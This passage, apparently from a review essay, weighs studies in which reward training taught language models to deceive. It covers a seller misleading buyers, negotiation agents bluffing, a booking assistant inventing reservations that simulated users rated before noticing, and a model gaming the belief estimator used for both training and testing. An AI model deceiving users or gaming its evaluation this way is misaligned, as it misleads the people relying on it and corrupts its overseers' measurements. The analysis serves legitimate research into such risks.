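The paper reports no significant sacrifice in task performance, but the task reward fell by about a quarter. Some loss is expected because the researchers made sure the house never fully matched what the buyer wanted, so an honest seller should lose some viewings that a dishonest one would get.

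Still, the penalty may not have caused the drop in task reward. KTO produced the same drop when trained only to maximize that reward, so the training itself seems to have worked badly. The table doesn't include a version of PPO trained only on the task, which would have shown how much the penalty reduces task reward. Filtered supervised fine-tuning looks like the better choice for anyone who needs both honesty and task performance, since it cut misalignment to about half that of the instruction-tuned model with almost no loss in task reward.

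The same measure also served as the training signal and the test. A model could improve its score by stating each fact in a form that the belief estimator parses easily. That would mostly be good in this task, because an honest seller should state the five facts clearly. But in conversations with more than five relevant facts, a model could state the listed facts accurately and mislead people about everything else.

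### Gullible partners, bluffing and honest persuasion

Simulated partners may be easier to fool than people, but Lewis and colleagues' results don't show that people saw through their agents' deception. The agents did much worse against people than against the imitation model, and people walked away from 43% of their negotiations with the agent that planned ahead. They were reacting mainly to its stubbornness, since it tended to repeat the same demand in different words. When they did make a deal, the agent outscored them, averaging 8.0 points to their 7.1.

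Gullibility also matters less than it seems to in Williams and colleagues' experiments. The model can find users who reward bad advice even when there are only a few. In the booking environment, even the most skeptical user would be fooled for a while, because the error is invisible. Real users would eventually discover it when they arrived at a hotel with no reservation, but the simulated users gave their ratings within two turns, before they could find out. Collecting ratings after the trip would let users penalize the lie, though many companies would find those ratings harder to get.

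A second objection is that some of these tasks invite bluffing. Bargainers normally hide how much they want the hats, just as Werewolf players lie, and both sides know it. On Carroll and colleagues' account, that awareness makes the influence less covert and so less manipulative. Averages that combine the bargaining game with nutrition advice, like the 26% figure, therefore mix accepted tactics with behavior most people would condemn. The objection doesn't apply to a bidder who invents qualifications or an assistant that invents a reservation, because the client and the traveler rely on those statements being true.

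The data best support the third objection, that honest persuasion also raises the reward. In El and Zou's sales task, people preferred the trained Llama model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. With simulated readers, the trained model gained almost 6 points over the untrained one, while the share of pitches flagged as misleading rose by only 0.32 points. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a win, they would explain about a twentieth of the gain. In the bargaining game, Abdulhai and colleagues found that telling models to maximize their points at all costs lowered belief misalignment.

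How much deception a reward teaches therefore depends on how often telling the truth earns it. Williams and colleagues left the model little chance of earning a reward honestly in the booking environment, where the booking always failed and users tended to give bad ratings when told about it. The researchers say they aimed to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible settings, not to estimate how common it would be.
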